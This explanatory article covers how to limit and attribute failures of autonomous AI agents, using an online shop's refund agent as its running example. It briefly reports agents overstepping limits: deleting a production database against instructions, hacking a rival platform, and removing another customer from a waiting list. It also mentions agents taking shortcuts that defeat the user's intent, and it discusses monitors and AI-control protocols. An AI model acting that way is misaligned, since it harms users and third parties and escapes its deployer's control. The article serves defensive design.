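# Standards for limiting, tracing and investigating failures of deployed autonomous AI systems

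## What it means to bound and attribute a failure

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Most agents today are built around a large language model. An agent can send an email, edit a database or move money itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on. When an agent fails, the damage may be done before anyone checks, and several companies may each have supplied part of the system that caused it. Standards for such failures aim to bound them, which means keeping any single failure small, and to attribute them, which means establishing afterwards what happened and who must answer for it. Aviation and nuclear power have had rules of this sort for decades, but much of the work on software agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

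Agents already do routine commercial work. In November 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) that agents on its customer-service platform could look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. A year later, AWS added three more capabilities to the same product line, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

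Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the parts of an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): a model, written instructions, memory, a capacity to plan, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. An agent usually also has controls and logging. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tools and enforces limits. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). For example, an agent that can search and read any file but write to none has considerable autonomy but little power to do damage.

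### A refund agent and the parties behind it

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's returns policy and, if the claim is valid, calls a payment tool. The shop rents the model from one company, bought the scaffolding from a second and uses a third company's payment tool. Some of the goods belong to independent sellers on the shop's site, and refunds on those goods come out of the sellers' balances. One Sunday, between midnight and six in the morning, the agent pays 900 refunds, totalling £36,000, to customers who were not entitled to them.

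| Party | In the example | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trains and hosts the model | Training and model updates | The shop's policy, tools and customers |
| Scaffolding maker | The vendor of the refund software | How the model's output becomes a tool call, and the checks in between | The inside of the model; how each shop configures the product |
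| Tool supplier | The payment company | What a payment request does | Why the request arrived |
| Deployer | The shop | Policy, permissions, spending limits, the choice to use an agent at all | The model's training, the vendor's code |
| User | The customer | What goes into the conversation | Everything behind the chat window |
| Affected third party | The independent sellers | Nothing | Almost everything, perhaps even that an agent was involved |

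The names for these roles vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the shop the "user" and use "deployer" for the intermediate firms that adapt a model to a purpose. The EU's AI Act calls the shop the "deployer" and the firm that builds a model or system the "provider". Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. Firms keep some knowledge confidential and miss some of the risks they create, and other risks arise only when two firms' components interact. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has placed the model in a particular architecture, with particular tools.

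One company can fill several of the roles. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to the businesses that build agents on it. Roles can also change after the sale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a downstream firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not.

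### Bounding

Bounding a failure means limiting in advance how much harm it can do, whatever its cause. Because a bound doesn't depend on predicting what will go wrong, it also covers faults nobody thought of.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control and took from it a definition of safety as "bounded harm even when failures occur". The US aviation regulator, for example, works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues propose a safety score equal to

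1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

the chance that the agent breaks a constraint, multiplied by how bad the breach is on average when it happens, taken away from one. They grade severity 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that does something disastrous in 1 per cent. No deployer would regard the two as equally safe, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides the rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents: most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. A good average is therefore no bound.

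The shop's scaffolding blocked any single refund above £60, and that limit held all night, but nothing limited the number of refunds. A cap of 20 an hour would have held the six hours to at most 120 payments and £7,200, even if nobody knew what had gone wrong. Instructing the agent to be careful would not have bounded the loss. In an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

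### Three senses of attribution

People use "attribution" for three different inquiries. Tracing a failure to its actor establishes which person or program performed the action. Tracing it to its technical cause establishes which fault or condition produced it. Tracing it to a responsible party establishes who must pay, put things right or face a penalty. The refund case shows that answering one of these questions doesn't automatically answer the others.

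Suppose the payment company's records tie all 900 refunds to a credential that only the agent uses. We then know that the agent issued the refunds, but not yet why. The model developer may have shipped an update, the vendor may have changed a prompt, or a customer may have found wording that triggers refunds and posted it online.

If the records are instead unclear because the agent shared its credential with two clerks and an overnight script, the shop's contract with its sellers still makes the shop liable for any refund paid in error. The sellers can claim on Monday morning without learning who or what sent the money, or why. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), similarly makes a business responsible for its agent's dealings with customers as it would be for an employee's, even if another firm designed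 or supplies the agent.

Engineers can also find the cause of a failure before they know which system acted or who will bear the loss. They might discover that the order-lookup tool began returning blank delivery dates at midnight, and that any program applying the returns policy would treat a blank as "never arrived". If the agent and the script shared a credential, the engineers still could not tell which of them sent a given refund. Nor would they know whether the shop, having paid the sellers, could recover the money from the tool's supplier.

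*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) separates causation from responsibility mathematically. For a harmful event ω, each component p of the system gets a number ρ(p, ω) for its causal contribution. A separate table, the "deployment-chain dictionary", then maps each component to a party. The result records each party's share along several dimensions of responsibility, with weights that someone has to choose and write down. Most of the legal dispute is over which party the table should list for each component. For example, no experiment on the refund agent can show whether the order-lookup tool should be assigned to the vendor or the shop.

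Writers who try to fill in such a table disagree. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the scaffolding the ultimate duty to protect the end user from harm, including by rejecting false results from tools, but gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all. Under the CMA's position, a consumer would keep very little of that final responsibility when the agent has broken consumer law. *Law at the Speed of AI* holds that recording a downstream firm as the system's owner does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. Better logs would not settle these disagreements, because they are about who ought to bear a loss.

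### Why autonomy strains older practice

A shop manager who reviews refunds on Friday can rely on a clerk making only so many mistakes by then, but the agent made one every 24 seconds. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for oversight to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm, and that people who must approve everything grow tired of alerts and start trusting the machine. Six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on triggers such as an incoming email, with no human involved during the task. The CMA nonetheless tells businesses to keep a human in the loop who actively checks the agent's decisions, while IMDA considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. For thousands of small refunds, IMDA's view seems more realistic, and it makes limits that work without human supervision more important.

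Behaviour also varies between identical runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to those tools scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign, since many were in search wording or date format. They may not be benign for a refund tool, where one of the arguments is the amount. The six models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, but *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports inconsistency on identical inputs in all four models it covers, including the somewhat newer Claude Sonnet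 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Reed and colleagues argue that a generative model's precise response is unpredictable and irreproducible, so studying individual breaches offers little insight into whether the service will act the same way again. Yagubyan's figures suggest that this is right about wording but too strong about actions, which mostly repeat. A tool that returns blank dates will also keep returning them until someone fixes it. Rare faults are harder to reproduce. If the agent misreads the policy in one run out of a hundred, an engineer who replays the case fifty times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the error.

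The same one-in-a-hundred fault produces about a hundred bad refunds in every ten thousand requests, because every conversation runs on the same model and the same instructions. A clerk who misunderstands the policy mishandles only the requests that come to that clerk. Engineers call a single fault that makes many copies or safeguards fail together a common-cause failure, and with agents it can affect many companies at once. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Reed and colleagues worry about a related effect in finance, where competing firms' agents, trained on overlapping data, may all make the same move at once without any agreement between the firms.

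Several organisations may each hold only part of the evidence about a failure. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), reporting on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered was an earlier tool call, and that another company may control the log of that call. Some logs may not exist. For 12 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had hit a rate limit. Reed and colleagues suggest that this might persist because a firm that monitors its agent closely creates evidence for its own liability, while a firm that does little monitoring can plead ignorance.

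### What counts as a standard

The word covers four kinds of text in this field, and they differ mainly in what happens to someone who ignores them.

Binding laws, such as the EU's AI Act and its revised Product Liability Directive, carry penalties or damages. The directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective software. In the UK, a business that breaks consumer law through its AI agent risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

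Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them, which happens often. Once the relevant EU standards exist, a developer who follows them for a high-risk system will be presumed to have complied with the AI Act. Staufer and colleagues found that general security and management certificates, such as ISO 27001, are more common among agent makers than published safety frameworks. Such a certificate shows that a company manages its information security in an orderly way, but it gives the shop no assurance about how many refunds an agent can pay in a night.

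Codes of practice and official guidance, such as IMDA's framework, set out what a regulator or an industry regards as good conduct. Compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Guidance can also weaken the law it explains. Reed and colleagues observe that once a regulator has published guidance, its enforcement policy often requires a firm that followed the guidance only to fix the problem for the future, so a duty to achieve an outcome becomes in practice something like a duty of due diligence.

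Researchers' proposals, such as the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues and the responsibility table described above, are not binding. They still matter because they are often the only texts precise enough to test an agent against.

### From limits to liability

On the night of the refunds, only the limits could act in time. The £60 cap worked, but there was no hourly cap. Everything after six o'clock depends on what the system had already recorded: which credential was used for each payment, and the agent's trace, a time-ordered record of what it received, reasoned, did and got back. With these records, the shop can work out whether it has to notify anyone, which depends on how each law defines an "incident". Investigators can then look for contributing factors, the conditions without which the loss would have been less likely or smaller. Who pays is decided after that, although the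 sellers will have asked about it from the start.

This sequence resembles what public administration scholars call accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles that counted 113 different conceptions of the term, but finds a common core of three phases: someone gives an account of what they did, someone else questions it, and a judgment follows. The outcome can be punishment, but it can also be redress or compensation, such as restoring the sellers' balances, or a guarantee that the failure will not happen again, which for the shop would mean an hourly cap and a test to prove that the cap works.

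Each stage can use only what earlier stages left behind. If the vendor keeps its logs for seven days and the first seller complains on the ninth, the shop will still owe the money but will have only its own records when it disputes the cause with the vendor.

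## Limiting the damage an agent can do

Limits on an agent have to be enforced outside the model, because a model can fail to follow its instructions. A shop can write "never refund more than £60" into the agent's prompt, but only a check in the scaffolding will reject a larger payment whatever the model does. IMDA similarly separates prompt-layer controls from structural and rule-based ones. No single control covers every kind of failure, so deployers usually need several.

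### Permissions, scope and isolation

Security engineers have long given each program only the rights its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends the same for agents. A refund agent, for example, needs to read orders and the returns policy and to request refunds. It doesn't need to change prices or open staff records, and if its credential doesn't allow those actions, a fault in the model can't cause them.

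Minimal permissions don't prevent an agent from doing harm with the permissions it needs. All 900 bad refunds used the one permission that the shop could not withhold. A list of permitted tools also does little to restrict a computer-use agent, which works through a screen and browser as a person would. IMDA points out that such an agent can do anything a person can do there, without specially defined tools. The limits must therefore be set on the account that the agent logs in to.

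An agent's permissions apply to all its jobs, and a task scope narrows them for one job. While the agent handles a complaint about one order, the scaffolding can restrict the payment tool to that order, the card used to pay for it and the price paid. This prevents the agent from sending a refund to the wrong account or refunding the same order twice. ASD (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had requested. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. A scope covering only the user's own entry would have blocked the change.

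Scope limits don't stop a request that has the right form but is based on wrong facts. If a blank delivery date caused the bad refunds, each refund may still have gone to the right card for the right order, and a rule that checks cards and prices would have allowed them all.

Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment where it can reach only listed files and network addresses. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. If the malware is at an unlisted address, an isolated agent can't download it. Network limits also protect outsiders, since a malfunctioning agent may overwhelm external systems with requests, a risk that the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia lists in its summary of the Singapore framework. But the refund agent has to reach the payment company, so isolation would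 not have prevented any of the shop's losses that Sunday. Isolation can also have undiscovered flaws, and Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 press report of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

### A bound on the loss

Caps on how much an agent can spend and how fast it can act limit the harm it can do with permissions it legitimately holds. They also let the deployer calculate the worst case in advance.

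Suppose the scaffolding allows at most r actions a minute and each action can lose at most v. Staff need d minutes to detect a fault and another h minutes to halt the agent. The agent can then take at most r × (d + h) faulty actions, which together lose at most r × v × (d + h). If the payment service also refuses to pay out more than a fixed total B, the loss cannot exceed B either. Both statements hold at once, so

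loss ≤ min(B, r × v × (d + h)).

An American shop might run the same refund software at a higher volume. Its agent can pay 6 refunds a minute of up to $200 each, and staff need 30 minutes to detect a fault and 5 more to halt the agent. In that time the agent could make 210 payments and lose the shop up to $42,000. With a hard cap of $5,000, the payment service would refuse the 26th full-value refund a little over four minutes after the fault began, limiting the loss to $5,000 before staff had detected the fault.

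Cutting detection time from 30 minutes to 10 would lower the worst case to $18,000 if there were no cap. With the $5,000 cap, faster detection lowers the worst case only if staff can detect and halt a fault within about four minutes. Detection still matters because caps usually reset. If the cap is daily and a fault begins shortly before midnight, the agent can lose $10,000 overnight.

The formula holds only if r and v are enforced maximums. The British shop had enforced v but not r. Its agent paid 2.5 refunds a minute, but nothing would have prevented it from paying 25, so the shop had no bound on its losses. To enforce the cap, the payment service must subtract each payment from the allowance before it considers the next one. Otherwise, several simultaneous requests may all be approved against the same remaining balance.

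Some losses, such as the disclosure of customers' addresses, have no agreed price, which makes v hard to put in dollars, but the shop can still cap the number of records the agent may open in an hour. The estimate of v also has to include the consequences of an action as well as its face value. One mistaken "never arrived" report might lead the refund agent to return $200, a stock agent to reorder the item and a loyalty agent to issue a voucher.

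### Copies and shared services

The American shop probably runs many copies of its agent at once. If fifty copies have the same fault and each has its own $5,000 cap, they can lose $250,000 without any copy exceeding its limit.

Separate caps would be less worrying if the copies failed independently. If each copy failed on one day in a hundred, the chance of all fifty failing on the same day would be 0.01⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁰⁰. But a common-cause failure, such as a bad update, hits every copy at once. If that happens on one day in a hundred, the shop loses the whole $250,000 on each of those days. A second model that reviews refunds offers little protection if it reads the same blank delivery date.

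The cap therefore has to apply to all fifty copies together, at the account that pays the money. A shared cap of $5,000 would limit the total loss to that amount, but it might also block legitimate refunds by mid-morning, and a single faulty copy could use up the whole allowance. A workable arrangement might cap each copy at $5,000 and all of them together at $20,000. One faulty copy could then lose at most $5,000 while the others keep working, and a fault in every copy could lose at most $20,000.

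The same problem is harder when agents do different jobs. Suppose the shop's order database can handle 2,000 lookups a minute, and the shop allows each of fifty agents 100. The agents can all stay within their limits and still send 5,000 lookups a minute. If the overloaded database starts returning blank dates, all fifty agents start paying bad refunds. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that, in a shared environment, one agent's actions become another agent's observations, so a small error can spread through the whole group.

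Limiting each agent separately does not limit the damage the agents can do together. The remedy is to also limit whatever they share, such as the database, the bank account or the message queue. Jenkins and colleagues also want deployers to analyse, before deployment, how one agent's failure could trigger failures in the agents that depend on it. Both remedies work well enough inside one company. When agents from several companies use the same supplier's service, the supplier can limit the load on its own system, but nobody can cap the total loss.

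### Approval before irreversible actions

Caps suit large numbers of small actions. The usual limit on a rare action that could do great damage at once is to require a person's approval. According to Cybersecurity Dive, ASD's guidance calls for approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. IMDA's examples include payments above a set amount.

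An approval threshold on single payments would have done little here, because none of the 900 refunds was large. A threshold on the running total would have done better. If the agent had needed approval after every £1,000, it would have stopped at about ten past midnight, after 25 refunds averaging £40, and waited for someone to wake up and approve more.

The more common criticism is that reviewers end up approving requests without properly checking them. If six refunds a minute need approval, the reviewer has ten seconds to read each complaint, find the order and check the policy. Reed and colleagues share IMDA's worry that such reviewers come to trust the machine, and leave it to the regulated firm to prevent this through training and internal processes.

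Experiments give the complaint some support. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. Reviewers sometimes missed the AI's errors and sometimes changed correct outputs to wrong ones. Having a person review an agent that already handles routine refunds well may therefore lower its accuracy. This seems a weaker argument against requiring approval to delete a database, where the purpose is to catch a rare disaster and wrongly refusing a few requests does little harm.

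Jenkins and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: the person must be able to intervene, understand the situation, have the authority to act, and have a procedure to follow. A clerk who sees only "Refund $180? Yes/No" can intervene but can't understand much of the situation. Showing the courier's tracking record beside the request would help, because that evidence doesn't come from the agent. Deployers can also check whether approval still works by monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, as IMDA suggests. A reviewer who has approved every request for a month, taking two seconds over each, has probably stopped reading them.

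Human reviewers are more effective when something else selects what they check. Li and colleagues cite AI-control experiments that improved safety by using a weaker but trusted model and a limited number of human audits to oversee a stronger, untrusted model. In the shop, a simple program could release ordinary refunds and send only unusual ones to a clerk.

### Rollback and delay

Rollback means restoring a system to its state before the failure. It turns a permanent loss into a temporary one, as long as the agent has no permission to change the backup. Databases are relatively easy to roll back because engineers can keep dated copies and a log of every change. But restoring an order database at 6 a.m. from a midnight copy also erases six hours of legitimate orders, unless someone can separate the good changes from the bad.

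Many actions outside the database cannot be rolled back. The shop cannot unsend an email, and once a customer has spent a mistaken refund, the shop has to recover the money from them. IMDA therefore considers whether an agent's actions are reversible when assessing the agent's risk. ASD's guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

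A deployer can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. Suppose the payment service holds every refund for w minutes before releasing the money, and halting the agent also cancels everything still on hold. The only money lost is then what the agent requested more than w minutes before the halt, so the bound becomes

r × v × max(0, d + h − w).

A 35-minute hold cuts the American shop's worst-case loss from $42,000 to nothing, provided staff detect the fault within 30 minutes. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days. If staff take six hours to detect the fault, the hold stops only the refunds issued in the last 35 minutes, so the shop still needs its cap.

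### How far apart to place human checks

Refunds are short, separate tasks, so checking a random sample is enough to reveal a widespread fault. A coding agent, however, may take a hundred steps that each build on the last, and a mistake at step nine can spoil the remaining ninety-one. Checking after every step would lose the benefit of the agent's speed. Li and colleagues derive a rule for how far apart the checks can be.

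They divide the work into units, such as one cycle of editing code, testing it and retrying. Each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that all the units before it were correct. A stretch of L units that starts from a correct state is then correct throughout with probability at least p^L. The deployer picks a target τ for that probability. Solving p^L ≥ τ for L gives the longest permissible stretch, where the brackets mean rounding down:

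L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋.

| Chance that a unit is correct (p) | Longest stretch if τ = 0.5 | Longest stretch if τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 units | 2 units |
| 0.99 | 68 units | 10 units |
| 0.999 | 692 units | 105 units |

A target of 0.5 is loose, since it accepts even odds that something in the stretch has gone wrong before anyone looks. It makes sense only if the check at the end is good. Li and colleagues therefore add a probability q that a check finds and corrects an error that is still there. Over k checks, the chance that at least one of them leaves an error behind is at most

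1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L) × q]^k.

For a task of 100 units with p = 0.95, a check every 13 units and q = 0.99, there are eight checks and the bound is 3.8 per cent. The bound is very sensitive to q. It rises to 33 per cent if the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, and to 89 per cent if the reviewer catches half. Rubber-stamping brings q close to zero, so the checks contribute almost nothing.

The bound for a single check at the end is lower, at 1 per cent, but Li and colleagues warn against ranking the two schedules on these figures. The 3.8 per cent counts any intermediate check that leaves an error behind, even if later work repairs it, whereas the 1 per cent counts only errors that survive the final check. The comparison also generously assumes that the final reviewer has the same 99 per cent success rate on a hundred units of accumulated work as on thirteen. A final check comes too late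 to stop anything irreversible. Whatever the value of L*, Li and colleagues call for a further check before each serious irreversible action, and automatic safeguards where the consequences come too fast for a person to intervene.

The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- The task starts from a correct state, and p holds for every history that could lead up to a unit. If the agent becomes less reliable as its record grows longer, p has to be the lowest value it reaches.
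- A unit counts as correct only if it has also done no irreversible harm.
- Checks never spoil correct work, and q already allows for mistakes that the correction itself introduces.

The units need not be independent, which is a strength because an agent's steps seldom are. But p and q have to be measured in the actual deployment. Li and colleagues suggest that time horizons measured by METR, an AI evaluation group, can help with p. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR found an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take skilled people about 20 minutes and 50 per cent on tasks that take them about 55 minutes. A constant error rate fitted to the 20-minute figure would predict 54 per cent at 55 minutes, so the assumption of a steady p was roughly right for that model, at least over that range. Newer models have a higher p and can go much longer between checks.

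### Stopping safely

An automatic stop halts the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, for instance when refunds in ten minutes exceed three times the usual number. It cuts the time needed to notice a fault from 30 minutes, when staff do it, to a few minutes or less. The threshold is a compromise, because one strict enough to catch small losses that would otherwise continue for weeks also halts the agent on every busy Saturday.

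A stop also depends on what its monitor can observe. Li and colleagues prove that if a good run and a bad run leave exactly the same record, a monitor that reads only that record must give the same answer for both, and so must be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, an agent's trace may look the same whether a parcel never arrived or its delivery date failed to load, and only outside information, such as the courier's data, can distinguish the two.

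Within those limits, a monitor can be far simpler than the system it watches, so engineers can verify it thoroughly even when they can't verify the system itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for AI components in cars, derived from a formal specification of safe outputs. It checks each output against the specification, regardless of what is happening inside the AI, and triggers a safe state if an output violates it.

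The safe state depends on the system. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022), also about vehicles, sets out three levels of increasing strength. A fail-silent function shuts down so its errors don't spread. A fail-safe function also moves into a safe state and can alert someone. A fail-operational function keeps working at the same level of safety after a fault. A fail-silent refund agent would shut down, while a fail-safe one would stop paying, put new requests in a queue and alert a clerk. A fail-operational one would need a backup that could keep paying correctly. A second copy of the same model wouldn't qualify, because it would probably have the same fault.

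Switching off is not always safe for software either. An agent that stops halfway through an exchange may have cancelled the order without returning the money. A 2016 working draft by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, a joint international standards group, describes another option, fail-soft, in which a system keeps working at reduced performance. According to the draft, online shops are expected to prefer this, while systems such as traffic signals give up normal service when they fail. The refund agent could reasonably combine the two approaches by stopping payments but continuing to answer questions about orders.

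IEEE published IEEE 7009, the standard devoted to fail-safe design, in July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). It sets out methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of any kind. Wallace, who chairs the working group behind the standard, calls it a requirement-based framework in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. The standard is free to read.

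In the 2017 document that authorised IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, IEEE planned procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving a system that did badly. IEEE reasoned that systems which keep running after a malfunction can harm users and society, so developers and operators need clear technical criteria for ending a failed or compromised operation. Descriptions of IEEE 7009 often mention the scale, but the 2017 document does not define its steps, and IEEE's scope statement for the published standard leaves it out. A buyer therefore shouldn't read a vendor's claim of conformity with IEEE 7009 as a grade. IEEE has since begun a companion project, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on how to intervene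 when a system in operation behaves anomalously.

### A way to report that a task cannot be done

Sometimes an agent should leave the decision to a person. An agent that handles refunds, for example, can't determine whether a refund is due if the delivery date is blank. If its only tools are "refund" and "reject", it will have to guess. A third tool could return the request to a clerk with a reason attached, such as "delivery date missing".

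ASD warns that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. Agents have less need for such shortcuts if they have an authorised way to stop and the deployer accepts a justified "cannot be done" as a proper result. A vendor paid for closing cases has a reason to tune the agent not to stop. The mechanism can also fail if the agent passes every awkward request to a person, or if nobody reads the requests it passes on.

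This tool cannot limit a loss as a cap does, because the model has to choose to use it. It may still help staff detect failures sooner. If forty reports of a missing delivery date arrived within ten minutes, the night staff would know both that something had broken and what it was.

### What limits cost

The shop bought the agent to save its staff time, so with this many restrictions the agent may no longer seem worth having. Official advice can strengthen that impression, since ASD (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks.

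The objection is mostly wrong for the refund agent. Caps and permissions narrow what the agent can do, but it can still choose its own steps, and on an ordinary day it never comes near a well-set cap. If a product recall brings 400 genuine refund requests in an hour, though, the cap will block many of them until a manager raises it. The delay is a real harm to customers, but a small one compared with the damage the agent could do overnight without a cap.

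The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where nobody can list in advance what the agent will need. An agent that rewrites a company's software, for example, needs broad access to it. The deployer can give the agent wide freedom inside an isolated copy and check its changes strictly before they go live. Li and colleagues take a similar approach to coding agents, with automatic checks during the work and, where the rules require it, a person's sign-off before release. They think almost no human checks are needed during the run when a machine can check every output against a specification that people have approved.

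Operators can also loosen limits as evidence accumulates. After three months without incident, the American shop might raise its cap from $5,000 to $10,000. That would double the worst-case loss, and the shop can weigh the extra $5,000 against the genuine refunds that the lower cap delayed.

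## Linking an agent's actions to a responsible party

When a payment company gets a refund request over the internet, it receives only a message. Before paying, it needs to know which agent sent the message and whether the party that agent acts for allowed the request. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent that acts for a specific person and has permission for what it is trying to do.

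An agent that logs in with a person's password fails the first of these tests, and this can lead to harm even if nobody acts in bad faith. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that uses a doctor's login for a patient portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens every record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent then suggests a diagnosis based on the text alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks.

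### Following one refund

Linking an agent's actions to a responsible party starts with an agent identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attaches this identifier to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history. The model's name can't distinguish between instances, since fifty copies of a refund agent may all run on the same model. A hash of the model (a short fingerprint computed from its weights) has the same weakness, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as only a partial identifier. Internet addresses are also unreliable identifiers because they change and several users can share one.

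The next step links the identifier to a person or company that can be held responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to the registry that connects a licence plate to a driver. It involves authenticating the responsible party's legal identity and then linking it to the agent. The payment company probably authenticated the shop's identity when it opened the shop's account, because financial firms must check who their customers are. The shop then only has to register "refund agent 7" under that account.

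The payment company now knows whose agent it is but not what the shop allows it to do. The shop states this in a delegation credential, such as "refund agent 7 may request refunds of up to £60 each on this shop's orders, until 6 a.m." The shop signs the credential with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the shop signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

Agent 7 then asks for £40 back on order 5512 and attaches the credential. The payment company checks that:

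- the shop's signature is valid
- the credential has not expired, and the shop has not withdrawn it
- a £40 refund on that order falls within its scope
- the sender holds agent 7's own key, so that a copied credential is useless to anyone else.

If everything matches, the company pays and files the credential with the payment. Some payment protocols tie the authorisation more tightly to the transaction. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a hash to bind a signed mandate to the transaction's contents, so changing the amount would invalidate the mandate. The protocol also returns a receipt. A later proposal limits each mandate to one use so that nobody can resubmit a valid one.

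All 900 bad refunds would have passed these checks, because the shop had authorised its agent to make payments of that kind. On Monday morning, the checks would have let the shop immediately rule out its two clerks and the overnight script, but they wouldn't have settled who should bear the loss.

An identifier can also carry certificates, such as one confirming that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. These certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

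### When the agent hands the job on

The refund agent might pass a complaint about a broken lamp to a sub-agent from another vendor, which examines the customer's photograph and requests the refund itself if the damage looks real. What the payment company can learn depends on how the sub-agent got its access. Access is usually granted through a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission.

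| How the sub-agent gets access | Who appears in the payment company's log | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a clerk's login | The clerk | Any sign that an agent was involved |
| The refund agent gives it a copy of its own token | The refund agent, for the shop | The sub-agent |
| It uses its own vendor's credential | The vendor | The shop and the refund agent |
| It exchanges the refund agent's token for one that lists every party | The shop, the refund agent and the sub-agent | No identity, but the permissions may be too broad |

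The last row is already possible with OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password. But as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. The exchange itself doesn't make the infrastructure limit the sub-agent's permissions to the one lamp, so a faulty sub-agent might be able to refund any order in the shop.

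*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy in which the service evaluates the whole chain instead of the last caller. It writes the chain as

Π = ⟨π₀, π₁, …, πₙ⟩, where πᵢ = (pᵢ, Kᵢ, tᵢ, τᵢ).

Here pᵢ identifies a party, Kᵢ is the set of things that party may do, tᵢ is the time at which it delegated, and τᵢ is how long the delegation lasts. The party at the end may do only what everyone in the chain was allowed to do:

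K = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

If the sub-agent's vendor lets it refund up to £100 but the refund agent's limit is £60, the limit for this job is £60. If the refund agent delegated the job at 2.00 a.m. and the delegation lasts five minutes, the payment company should refuse a request that arrives at 2.06.

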